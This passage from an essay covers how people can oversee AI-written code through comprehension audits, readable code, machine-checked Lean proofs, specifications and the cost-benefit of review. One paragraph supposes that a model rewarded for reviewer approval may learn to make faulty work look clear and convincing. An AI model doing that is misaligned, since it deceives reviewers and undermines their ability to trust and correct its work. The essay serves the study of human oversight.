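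A live explanation may be another example. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that independent auditors pick pieces of work at an AI company and ask the people responsible to explain them at short notice, without help from AI. If they can't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on that work. Auditors wouldn't need to examine everything. If a quarter of the work would fail, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17). Nobody has tried this at an AI company, and people can understand their code and still overlook a defect.

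Reputation can also mislead a supervisor, as Levin's did with the Linux patch. There is little evidence that this happens often, only one well-documented case and the small effect of seniority that Butler and colleagues found.

An agent's reputation can also mislead, because the model behind it may change while its name stays the same. Qi and colleagues found that maintainers accepted more performance changes from agents with a good record in the project, but that record may have come from an older model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. That makes sense if the record covers the same model and the same kind of task. Chains of oversight like those Engels and colleagues studied depend even more on inherited trust. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of being right,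 all five have a 59% chance of being right.

Supervisors can also ask for work that is easier to check. Lamb did this with the DataFusion change, which shrank from more than 1,200 lines of code and tests to 191. The rewrite used what Lamb calls transcript tests, which are designed for people to understand. At 200 lines an hour, reading the change would take less than one hour instead of more than six.

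The saving came late, because Lamb had to read enough of the long version to know what to ask for. A project gains more if it gets the readable version at the start, and some researchers want coding agents to provide this by default. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) would require agents to write code in a restricted form, stating what kind of data each part handles and which conditions must always hold. Reviewers could then check specific conditions instead of trying to understand everything. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) suggests matching the evidence to the task, for example by showing a web page as an image or summarising how a data-processing program treats missing values.

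One change that a maintainer chose as a success story can't show that readable code raises the catch rate. A summary may be wrong, as Gong and colleagues found with some agents' descriptions, so making the code itself readable is safer than adding an explanation. If companies train models on people's approval, a model rewarded whenever a reviewer finds its work clear and convincing may learn to make faulty work look that way. Maintainers have mostly avoided this problem because their verdicts affect training only indirectly. Still, the DataFusion example shows that a reviewer willing to refuse unreadable work can move much of the effort back to whoever produced it.

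### Work that a machine can check

In some fields, nobody has to read the work to know that it is right. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released it on November 20, 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line proof as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). At 200 lines an hour, a person would need 85,000 hours to read it, or more than 40 years of full-time work.

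This was possible because the proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. People only had to check that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof added no assumptions, and that the checking program worked. The statement is short, and mathematicians had agreed on what it meant long before anyone could prove it. It therefore doesn't matter whether the prover is more capable than its checkers, or whether anyone trusts the prover.

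A version with 76,000 lines appeared on November 25, and Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that computer checks confirmed it too. The shorter proof is no more correct than the longer one, but people are more likely to learn something from it. In DataFusion, though, the maintainers needed the shorter version just to judge whether the change was right.

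Programmers can prove things about software too, but first they have to state exactly what it should do. For a function that sorts a list of numbers, "the output is in ascending order" isn't enough, because a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Adding "the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times" fixes that, and a computer could then check a proof that covers every possible list. But a function that takes a year to sort a thousand numbers still meets both conditions. A proof like this wouldn't have caught the lost marking in the Linux patch either, since losing the marking could affect only the kernel's speed.

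Most software has no complete specification, and writing one could take as much work as writing the code. Often only the maintainers know what a program should do, and that changes as users ask for new features. A specification can also be wrong, as was the proposal about regular expressions that Toub gave an agent.

Partial specifications still help. In the experiments where Claude and other AI reviewers missed some of the planted errors, Zietsman also ran tests based on written examples of the correct behaviour. These caught all 15 errors, including the misplaced diagnosis code that all four AI reviewers had missed. The comparison was unfair, because the tests targeted errors that Zietsman already knew about. But an example written before the agent starts work gives the reviewer something to check the code against, and a computer can rerun it after every change. Maintainers would then spend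 less time reading code and more time deciding what the software should do, which they know better than any agent does.

### Mistakes that projects can refuse or repair

Most of the errors maintainers see in AI-written code are unintentional, so nobody has tried to hide them. Someone who deliberately submitted harmful code would try to make it hard to spot, so maintainers would probably catch less of it than their record with ordinary mistakes suggests.

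Maintainers can also refuse anything they don't have time to understand. If DataFusion closes a useful pull request, its users keep the software they already have. Some projects refuse all outside code and carry on. Refusing is much harder for a company that relies on AI for most of its work, particularly if its competitors are accepting more. People also can't approve every step of an agent that takes thousands of actions a day. The Singapore Consensus instead recommends human decisions at set points, with closer checks on actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to reverse.

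Most code changes are easy to reverse, which affects how much review is worthwhile:

expected saving from a review = chance of a defect × chance that review catches it × cost of the defect if merged

Suppose 5% of changes have a defect and an hour's review catches 60% of them. If a merged defect takes ten hours to repair, the review saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.3 hours, less than the hour it takes. If the repair takes 1,000 hours, the same review saves an average of 30 hours. Approving a small change after a quick look can therefore be reasonable, even though some defects will get through.

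The calculation no longer holds when nobody can repair the damage. Maintainers could fix the Base64 decoder and curl once somebody found the flaws, although users remained exposed until they installed the new version. But when AI writes the code that trains the next AI model, a mistake can end up in that model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that people may never detect such a mistake, and that fixing it means training the model again.
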